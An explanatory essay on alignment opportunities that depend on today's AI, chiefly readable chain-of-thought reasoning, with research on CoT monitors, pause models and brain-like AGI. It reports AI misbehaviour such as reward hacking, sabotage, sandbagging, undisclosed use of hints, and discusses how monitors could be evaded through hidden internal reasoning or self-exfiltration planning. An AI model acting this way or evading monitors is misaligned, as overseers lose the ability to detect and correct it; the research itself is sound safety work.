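# AI alignment opportunities that depend on today's systems and may close with delay

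## Three features of today's AI that safety plans rely on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them from pursuing other aims that would harm people. In much of this work, researchers read what a model wrote while it worked on a task, check whether the result is good, change the training, and check again.

Safety plans rely on three features of today's AI that developers mostly did not choose for safety reasons. Models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Their abilities are still close enough to those of human experts for the experts to judge their work. A handful of firms train the most capable models, so there are few parties to persuade or regulate. Each feature is a safety lever, meaning a feature of AI systems, or of how they are made, that people can use to make the systems safer.

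Some researchers conclude from this that certain alignment work is possible only while AI systems stay roughly as they are. Delaying research usually just postpones the results, but delaying this work can make it impossible. Suppose a team wants to learn how deceptive plans form in AI models by reading thousands of pages of the models' reasoning. If developers move to models that write very little down before the team starts, the team will need a different method, and there may not be one.

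A lever's closing cause is whatever weakens it. This could be rising capability, a new technical method, the spread of hardware and know-how, or a choice developers make to cut costs. The cause matters for the debate over pausing AI because the usual case for halting frontier training is that it gives alignment research more time. A halt protects a lever that closes only because models get more capable, but if the lever keeps closing during the halt, the extra time is worth less than it seems.

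### How current systems work

Frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, are mostly large language models. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. Each new token takes one pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, the model keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates those numbers using information from earlier tokens, then passes them to the next layer.

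The stack has a fixed height, which limits how many steps in a row the model can compute before it has to write something. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares this to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in your head. The first partial product, 17,468, is easy enough, but you have to remember it while you work out the next one. Schoolchildren use scratch paper for this, and a language model can use its own output in a similar way because it reads back every token it has written.

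Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If that probability were one tenth, the loss would be about 2.30 and the perplexity 10.

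After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through RL, to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts.

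Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for a standard transformer is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Much of the field's progress has come from using more compute. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the original GPT, and the innovations between them were almost entirely in high-performance computing rather than model design. The expense of large training runs is also a large part of why so few firms compete at the frontier.

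People in the field use "paradigm" for the combination of design, training method and style of use that most frontier developers share at a given time. Until about 2024, the paradigm was pretraining followed by RL on human ratings. Since then, it has been pretraining followed by heavy RL that teaches the model to reason in text. A stronger model within the same paradigm might weaken a safety lever gradually, whereas a new paradigm could remove one more or less at once.

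### What each feature lets people do

Readable reasoning lets an overseer check a model's plan for trouble before the model acts on it. The usual tool is a CoT monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another agent's actions and written planning. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Korbak (2025) listed what such monitors look for, including reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its task is scored; sabotage, such as deliberately adding bugs to code; obedience to malicious instructions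 planted in the data; and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Models have quite often written in their chain of thought that they were about to do these things. Korbak concedes that a chain of thought is not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, but argues that it may be faithful enough in many of the cases people care about.

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can predict some aspect of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the overseer can observe. The latest evidence suggests that it is declining. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought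 as developers scale them up. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how well models reason without writing anything and how far models can alter their written reasoning on request, which they call imperfect proxies. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, relayed a press report that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model reveals less of a model's thinking. If the report is right, design may matter as well as scale.

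Human-comparable ability is easier to overlook, because people only notice that they could check a machine's work once they no longer can. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment was still on "easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. His team could read and understand what the models produced, and it relied on that when making training data, going through transcripts and measuring progress. (The judgement gets older with every new model.)

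The most ambitious use of this lever is to have AI do the alignment research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike wanted AI to take over 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks, because research output could then grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The tasks ranged from implementing and running machine-learning experiments to working out which experiments are worth running. By 2026 he described the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Such a model could then take on the harder job of aligning systems far more capable than people.

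The plan therefore depends on AI within a certain range of capability. The AI has to be good enough to do alignment research, but close enough to its human colleagues in ability that they can tell good research from bad. Leike thinks this is feasible because alignment research is his team's area of expertise. Above this range, the method stops working as it does now, and he compares the situation to raising a score on a test that you can't see and don't fully trust. If models pass through the range before anyone has built a trustworthy research assistant, the easiest time to build one will have passed.

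The small number of frontier developers makes agreements between them practicable, and would be just as useful if models were completely opaque. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal that came out of work at the research institute GovAI, describes one possible agreement. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops certain research and development activities, and the other developers stop related work once they hear about it. They then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and nobody resumes until the model meets certain safety thresholds.

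A scheme like that is easier to sustain with fewer firms, because each one gives up ground to its competitors while it waits, and will only do so if it believes the others are waiting too. The number of pairs that have to trust one another rises from ten with five firms to 1,225 with fifty. The scheme would become harder to sustain if computing got cheaper, expertise spread, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, became strong enough.

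### How the idea arose

Readable reasoning surprised many people in the field. Korbak began his talk by recalling that about ten years earlier, he and others had assumed that capable agents would be black-box neural networks that reason in high-dimensional spaces of numbers. Overseers could have watched what such agents did, but not seen their goals, beliefs or plans. "But we were lucky," he said, stressing that it had been far from clear that language would be the path to capable agents.

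Leike gave much the same account in a December 2022 essay, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. A few years earlier, he wrote, it had looked as if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, would come from RL agents trained from scratch in games and multi-agent environments. Those agents would have learned to maximise simple scores, such as survival or winning, and would have known little about human values. Language models, by contrast, start from what people have written. They also made it conceivable to build an AI that does alignment research, and Leike set the comparatively modest goal of aligning one system that could make more progress on alignment than people can.

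Not everyone shared the old expectation. The Next Web (2022) reported doubts inside DeepMind, the laboratory most associated with RL. Raia Hadsell, its director of robotics, pointed to the difficulty of designing a reward that would lead to AGI, and cofounder Shane Legg suspected that RL might have to be combined with other learning algorithms. Doubting that RL would be enough is still far from predicting that AI systems would reason in English. At least one alignment researcher had come closer to that prediction in 2015 and 2016, sketching AI systems that would work through hard problems by chain of thought and by splitting them into smaller tasks.

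The picture changed partly because users found that GPT-3 could solve mathematics problems it had previously failed if they asked it to show its work first. In August 2022, Lanham's post *Externalized reasoning oversight* proposed overseeing this written reasoning as a research direction for aligning language models. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* later predicted that the first AGIs would have language models at their core, that no effective plan to defeat humanity would fit into a single pass through such a model, and that the models would solve complex tasks by writing English text. It called this "likely", meaning a probability of around 20 percent, given AGI before 2030.

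That's not a high number for an enthusiast, and others were more pessimistic. In a forum debate that began in 2023, one sceptic expected that heavier training on results would teach models to plan internally, and that chains of thought would become less faithful as models became more capable, and he offered to bet on it. An optimist in the same debate offered to bet that AI systems would keep working by imitating human steps of thought.

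Reasoning models at first supported the optimists' view, because their reasoning was mostly legible. Even then, the people who welcomed this legibility did not expect it to last by default. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the opportunity fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from several frontier laboratories. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) named changes to RL rewards and to model architecture as two ways of losing this opportunity.

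This history supports the worry that a feature which arrived by luck could be lost the same way during a delay. It also suggests that waiting can bring new opportunities. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. A plan drawn up in those years would have gained a great deal by waiting. Someone who postpones a plan today might likewise find a better opportunity than the one they lost, though it would be rash to count on it.

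Whether a pause would preserve these features therefore depends largely on what threatens them. Suppose every frontier developer agreed to train no model with more compute than today's largest. Capability would rise more slowly, and experts would probably be able to check an AI's work for longer. But researchers could still test designs that write down less of their reasoning, since small models are enough for that, and chips and know-how would keep spreading to new firms. Which of the three features are really disappearing, what is causing each to disappear, and would this or any other pause stop it?

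## When delay costs a safety plan its chance

The claim that some alignment work has to happen soon, pause or no pause, rests on five premises about a safety lever and a project that uses it:

1. The lever helps people make AI safer.
2. It will weaken before a postponed project could finish.
3. The project needs the lever and could not get the same results without it.
4. The results stay useful after the lever has gone.
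5. Nothing equally good takes its place.

The team that wants to learn how deceptive plans form by reading models' chains of thought may not need to start soon. If models leave such plans out of the text, the team will learn little from it and lose nothing by waiting. If models still write out their reasoning in 2035, the team can wait until then. It can also wait if it could learn as much from what models do as from what they write. Findings that hold only for models that reason in text will lose most of their value once developers stop making such models. And if researchers can one day read a model's internal numbers as easily as its text, losing the text will hardly matter.

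Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a 33 percent chance. That could still justify a cheap project with a large potential benefit. But the premises aren't independent, and the claim that the opportunity will shrink is hard to reconcile with the claim that the results will last. The more thoroughly a new kind of AI removes readable reasoning, the less likely it is that lessons from readable models will apply to it. The argument is strongest when the opportunity disappears but what people made with it keeps working. This could be true of an agreement signed while five firms led AI development, or of a trustworthy AI assistant built while experts could still check its work.

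Developers can also keep their old models. A team in 2030 could run a 2026 model and read its reasoning, provided the developer had stored the parameters and gave the team access. It would have lost the chance to study the most capable models of its own day in this way, or to influence how developers train them. (Nobody can put a market with five firms in it into storage.)

Whether the work is urgent even during a pause depends on the closing cause.

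### Four closing causes

AI becomes more capable through training, so if nobody built better AI, experts' ability to check its work could stay much the same for a decade. Stopping the growth of training runs would not be enough to achieve this, though. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms, they estimate, also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, and improvements after pretraining add roughly another factor of three, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic. If those other two trends continued, capping only compute would still permit something like a ninefold yearly gain, but they might well slow without ever larger training runs to support them.

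New methods often come from research on small models, so this cause runs roughly with the calendar unless a pause covers research too.

The spread of hardware and know-how is tied even more closely to the passage of time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, after three years it is one twenty-seventh of what it was, and many more firms can afford a training run that was once affordable to only a handful.

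Developers' choices follow no schedule. A firm could adopt a less readable design next month to save money, or never adopt one. Other people can sometimes talk a firm out of such a choice or get it reversed, but nobody can undo a published discovery.

These causes interact. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that frontier developers won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep giving better results. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. So a new method can exist for years before a developer adopts it and it threatens a lever. A compute cap also stops scaling, so it might send developers to those proposals sooner, a drawback Alexander doesn't discuss.

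### The cost of waiting, in numbers

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose an open lever closes at a constant rate of *h* a year, so that the chance of its still being open after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). A project that starts after a delay of *D* years and then needs the lever for *R* years finishes only if the lever lasts for the whole period:

P(finish) = exp(−*h*(*D* + *R*))

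Suppose *h* is 0.5, which gives the lever a half-life of about 1.4 years, and the project takes one year. Suppose also that a one-year pause cuts *h* to 0.1 while it lasts. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured *h* for any of the three levers.

| Case | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, work starts now | exp(−0.5) | 61% |
| No pause, work starts after a year | exp(−1.0) | 37% |
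| One-year pause, work starts when it ends | exp(−0.1 − 0.5) | 55% |
| One-year pause, work done during it | exp(−0.1) | 90% |

The pause helps a team a lot if it works throughout. A team that waits for the pause to end before starting does worse than one that starts today with no pause, as long as the pause leaves some risk that the opportunity will close. This matters because people often think of a pause as spare time, which makes them more likely to postpone the work.

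Cutting *h* from 0.5 to 0.1 is also hard. If the causes of closing act independently, their rates add up. Suppose rising capability accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5, and the pause stops only that. The rate during the pause is then 0.3, and a team that works through the pause has a 74 percent chance of finishing, compared with 45 percent for one that waits.

Waiting might bring better tools, especially AI that does the research faster. In this model, a delay improves the chance of finishing only if it shortens the work by more than the length of the delay. A one-year project has a 61 percent chance whether it starts now or waits a year for an AI that can do all the work instantly. Longer projects have more to gain from waiting. A three-year project has a 22 percent chance if it starts today, but a 37 percent chance if a year's wait brings tools that cut the work to one year.

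A constant rate is a simplification. Most levers fade gradually rather than disappear all at once, and a team that gets halfway usually has some useful results. The rate could also climb as AI speeds up AI research, or jump after a pause if developers release everything they worked out during it. If *h* is 1 in the year after the pause, the waiting team's chance drops from 55 to 33 percent, which is lower than if it had waited the same year with no pause.

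The closing rate could also fall over time. Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so he puts even odds on an equally important advance within nine years and 25 percent on one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the family of methods on which language models are built, he puts even odds on sixteen years and 25 percent on five. For transformers, the rule implies a closing rate of about 11 percent a year now and half that after nine more years without such an advance, because each year a paradigm survives is some evidence that it is hard to replace. Alexander treats the rule's estimates as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will soon add to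 their efforts.

### Which work can wait

The formula also gives a result the same value whenever it arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to doubt this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014, when advanced AI looked decades away. The further off a threat is, he argued, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it, so the same hour of work is worth more later, other things being equal. For example, someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

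Ord then gave four reasons why other things are often not equal. Changing course does more good the earlier it happens. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Some work leads others to do more work later, and he thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred future hours. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that its stages have to be done in order. He was least sure of this last reason, and noted that the examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

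In 2014, Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction and building capacity, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done that year had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible or that won it academic respect.

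Ord's list of effects leaves out opportunities that close, which can outweigh the effect he worried about most. He had a horizon of 25 to 35 years in mind, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for even odds of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. If research becomes ten times as valuable over 25 years but depends on an opportunity that may close, a closing rate of about 9 percent a year is enough to cancel the gain. At the rate of 0.5 used above, a tenfold gain would justify waiting at most 4.6 years. Ord allowed that he might have missed a major effect. Nearsightedness must also have become less of a problem since he wrote, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on. How much less is open to dispute. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that plans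 should take this uncertainty seriously.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more narrowly which problems people can leave to AI more capable than themselves. They agree that some can wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little point in people searching for drug candidates now, because AI will soon find far more. Their growth estimates make this a serious argument for waiting. They expect the total research effort of AI systems, once it equals that of human researchers, to grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 percent a year for human effort today. A year after reaching that point, AI could in principle do a year's worth of human research in about two weeks, though experiments that take a fixed time would slow it down.

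But they also describe opportunities that close before such help arrives. Some involve setting precedents. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, for example, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Other opportunities close because treaties take years to negotiate and people take years to train, and superintelligent AI might not speed up either very much.

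The third kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise now to share the benefits if they get there first, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to either than a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise. The same logic applies to closely matched AI firms, which gives them a reason to negotiate before one pulls ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about machine-learning researchers, who could collectively refuse to work for firms that cross certain lines. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

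These examples are mostly about institutions and power, and they concern what can be left to superintelligence that is already aligned. Alignment research can't wait for that, but it could wait for something weaker, such as the roughly human-level research assistant that Leike wants to build, if the assistant arrives before the opportunity closes. An AI that could read a million pages of reasoning overnight would be very useful to a team studying deception, provided the models worth studying still wrote out their reasoning. Some early work also brings the assistant closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering good data and well-defined questions in advance, because in a period of very rapid progress, getting help even a few months earlier could be very valuable.

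### Would the results outlast language models?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has a sharper version of Ord's worry about nearsightedness. He thinks most of his colleagues are studying the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never manage projects such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He expects such projects to require a different paradigm, "brain-like AGI", which would use the learning methods of the human brain. His evidence that such methods exist is the brain itself, whose design stayed more or less unchanged while people invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody yet understands how it works. He guesses that someone will figure it out in "probably 5 to 25 years", but has little confidence in the numbers.

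In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that lessons from language models might not apply to brain-like AGI. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text as people would, so it gets most of its abilities from imitating people and picks up human-like habits along with them. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RL on human ratings and 30 percent after RL on tasks with checkable answers. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises. Brain-like AGI would not learn by this kind of imitation. Its aims would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that doesn't produce a ruthless schemer. If he is right, years of decent behaviour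 by language models would be almost no evidence of how their successor will behave.

He expects oversight methods to fail as well. In many plans, a weaker, trusted AI checks a small sample of a stronger AI's decisions. But brain-like AGI would keep learning as it worked. After the stronger AI had spent six months developing a company's strategy, the weaker one could not judge a single decision without learning much of what the stronger one had learned. Learning this might also change the weaker AI's motives in the same way it had changed the stronger one's.

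All three levers would be lost at once. Byrnes suspects that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train human-level AI, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then train a superintelligence. Getting from a system that seemed irrelevant to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, which would leave experts very little time with AI of about their own ability. The design also doesn't require written reasoning. Byrnes thinks the people doing the research that matters use toy models and publish openly, so a pause on frontier language models would miss their work.

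Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in his comments on the essays. He expects three kinds of technique to carry over "straightforwardly" to a new paradigm: training on human ratings, interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers mean) and control (measures meant to keep an AI from doing damage even if it tries to). He also thinks there would be time to adapt them, because a weaker version of the new AI would come first, perhaps combined with a language model and running on far more hardware than the finished version needed. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

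Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about training from human ratings, at least if the new AI is as he describes. Ratings work in language models because they gently favour some habits the model already has over others. In brain-like AGI, the reward would have to build the habits from nothing, and a rating of behaviour can't distinguish an AI that avoids bad acts from one that avoids being caught. His objections have less force against methods of testing oversight, such as planting a known act of sabotage and counting how often the overseers notice. Those methods need an AI that acts and someone who watches it, whatever the AI's design, although testers would have to repeat them often on a system that kept learning.

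Institutions depend even less on the paradigm. Ord made the general point that money, influence and committed people hold their value under uncertainty, because others can redirect them once the problem is clearer. Byrnes is pessimistic about regulation, but he too would like governments to announce that AI companies can work together on safety without breaking antitrust law. He calls such measures slightly helpful.

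Results could also go out of date without a new paradigm. Byrnes accepts that the language models of mid-2025 were mostly not scheming, and attributes this to how much of their behaviour came from imitating people. The imitated share shrinks as developers add more RL on checkable tasks, so a reassuring result may not hold two model generations later, even with the same architecture.

Even so, Byrnes does not think alignment research can wait. He wants researchers to solve the problem before brain-like AGI looks relevant to anyone, and he uses neuroscience to study reward functions, which requires none of the three levers. He objects to research that applies only to language models, and if he is right, some projects would lose much more of their value than others. A catalogue of the phrases that one family of models produces before cheating would be nearly worthless, while experienced testers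 with a legal right to examine developers' systems would still have plenty of work to do.

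## Why current models reason in readable text, and what overseers learn from it

How long models will keep reasoning in readable text depends partly on why they do it. They do it partly because of the design of the transformer, which can't reason for long without producing text. If readable reasoning were only a habit, developers could train it away by accident.

### Why long thinking goes through text

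A transformer's layers pass their results only to higher layers. In a model with 100 layers, a result first computed in layer 80 is available to layers 81 to 100, for this token and later ones, but never to layer 10. If each layer can do one step of a calculation, the model can do at most 100 steps that each depend on the one before. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it only adds calculations that run in parallel.

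A model can pass results from its top layers back to its bottom layers only by writing a token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this fact. If each pass allows at most 100 steps in a row, a calculation of 1,000 sequential steps needs at least ten passes, with nine written tokens between them. It will usually need many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

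This explains why the model has to write something, but people can read what it writes for a different reason. Models learned to write by predicting human text, so they mostly use words as people do. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, and overseers would then learn nothing from them. Korbak and colleagues combine the two points in what they call the externalized reasoning property. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about the models developers have trained so far, and further training could make it false.

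The way developers train reasoning models also helps explain why the text is often candid. Before these models existed, people asked a chat model to "think step by step", and training pushed that reasoning, like the rest of the model's output, to look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly score the final result, not the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes.

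*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, also from 2025, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on questions that included a misleading cue. The largest gaps in monitorability appeared when the cue was unethically obtained information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.

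### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might think out loud: necessity, when it can't do the task without writing, and propensity, when it could but tends to write anyway. An overseer can rely more on necessity, because a model with something to hide can't stop writing and still succeed. If the model only has a propensity to write, its text may still reveal what it is hiding, but text with no sign of a problem is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

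They argue that a model would probably need to reason in text to cause the most severe harms. To copy itself out of a developer's servers, or to sabotage a project unnoticed for weeks, a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. That takes a lot of working memory, so some of the planning should appear in the text.

Korbak and colleagues concede that overseers who read a model's reasoning can miss misbehavior in two ways. First, the text might contain only the innocent-looking part of the reasoning, while the model does the incriminating part in internal computations that the text doesn't show. Second, some dangerous acts take hardly any thought. An agent with authority over payments, for example, doesn't need an elaborate plan to approve a fraudulent one. They expect this second gap to matter more as people come to trust AI routinely with high-stakes tasks.

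They also list ways in which developers could lose the readable text:

- Developers might scale up RL that scores only results. Nothing in such a score rewards legible English, so the writing may drift away from it.
- Developers might train on the chain of thought directly, for example by rewarding shorter or less offensive reasoning. The text might then reflect how the model decides less accurately.
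- Pressure on the final answer might spill over into the reasoning, because largely the same parameters produce both.
- New architectures might let models do long reasoning in their internal numbers.

Rising capability is another threat, because a more capable model can do more within each pass, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. It may also detect that someone is monitoring it. But everything on the list above depends on methods and developers' choices, so a cap on training compute would limit the first item at most.

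Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, if monitorability fell during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They don't ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case, because some training on the reasoning might make models safer. They call chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect and recommend investing in it only alongside other safety research.

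### How much monitors catch

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early demonstration, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploited flaws in their scoring, their reasoning often made this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors that read the reasoning could catch more of these exploits than monitors that saw only the models' actions.

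OpenAI made the same comparison much more broadly in December 2025, with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some evaluations change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict from the model's reasoning or actions something OpenAI can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

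OpenAI reports the results as a score called G-mean². In statistics, the G-mean is normally the geometric mean of two rates, the share of bad cases a monitor flags and the share of good cases it lets through, so its square is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that gets 90 percent of each kind of case right scores 0.81.

In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only actions and answers. OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which was the clearest exception. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, since a model can agree with someone without planning anything.

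Monitorability improved when models reasoned for longer. It also improved when OpenAI asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", provided the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply. The reply alone helped less. Models were not very forthcoming with the user but revealed more in their chain of thought.

Developers can often choose between a large model and a smaller one that matches it by reasoning for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can stay out of the text. A smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor, but it uses extra computation every time it runs. If the developer would otherwise have spent that computation on longer reasoning by the large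 model, choosing the smaller one means a slight loss of capability. OpenAI calls either drawback the monitorability tax, and thinks developers may one day have to accept it to deploy their models safely.

The tax looks small in these experiments, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model in the family fell well off the trend. OpenAI also tested capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and didn't count the longer wait for an answer. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid the tax if their competitors do.

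OpenAI's tests covered GPT-5 Thinking, o3 and o4-mini, among others, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. RL hardly changed monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, though the company warned that much larger runs might change it. In the 2026 OpenAI study described earlier, Pachocki and colleagues expect monitorability to fall as developers scale models up. The December result on model size already suggested this, so "fairly monitorable" reasonably describes the models of late 2025 but may be too generous for those of late 2026.

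### How far models can plan without writing

The argument that models need written reasoning would fail if they could plan many steps ahead in a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested this with a puzzle that has no shortcuts. Several equally long paths lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one path, and has to name the first point after the centre on that path. All the paths look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route, and each extra point adds a step.

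Xu and colleagues trained models on the correct final answers without the steps in between. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve puzzles with three steps, and the vastly larger GPT-4o managed five. Outsiders can't train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues switched off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt, and it reached seven. The standard for passing was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. When models could write out the steps, they solved puzzles with twenty, the most tested, after only 20 updates to their parameters.

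So an enormous increase in scale added only about four steps. This is good evidence that models don't develop long unwritten planning by themselves, at least on this kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence about what they could learn if someone taught them deliberately. Xu and colleagues note that Saparov and colleagues (2025) got small transformers to plan at least 15 steps in a single pass by training them on a mixture of easy and hard problems. After training on five-step puzzles, GPT-4o also did better than chance on some puzzles with more steps than it could learn from directly. The ceiling therefore depends partly on current training methods, and a developer who wanted to raise it could start from these results.

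Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which was recent at the time, but OpenAI was already using GPT-5.6 by July. They also can't say whether the same limit holds for tasks such as writing code or proving theorems, where a model might find shortcuts that don't exist in the puzzle.

In July 2025, Emmons and colleagues published *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the chain of thought tends to match the model's actual reasoning when the model can't do the task without it. The models of mid-2025 are several generations old, but the argument applies to any later model that still has to write in order to plan.

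### Does an unfaithful account still help?

A chain of thought (CoT) is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Critics of CoT monitoring have plenty of evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful. An early reply to these critics, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, traces much of the dispute to two papers from 2023. In one, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a feature that biased the answer. The models' answers changed with the feature, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

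*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, found the same with reasoning models. The researchers gave a model a question along with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The model often used the clue without disclosing it.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an explanation. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38 percent of the 42 papers on medical AI and 63 percent of the 27 on autonomous systems, though both samples are small. This is a serious criticism of a doctor who accepts a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis, but an overseer checking whether a model is plotting something needs much less from the text.

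METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied in August 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that models use the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks, so it should be most informative when they can't do the task without it. Anthropic's clues were so simple that a model could use them in a single pass and had no particular reason to write about them.

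METR therefore repeated the experiment with 131 clues, ranging from trivial to quite complicated, and replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. A right answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. In 21,272 runs, the model needed to reason in writing to work out the clue. METR found three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

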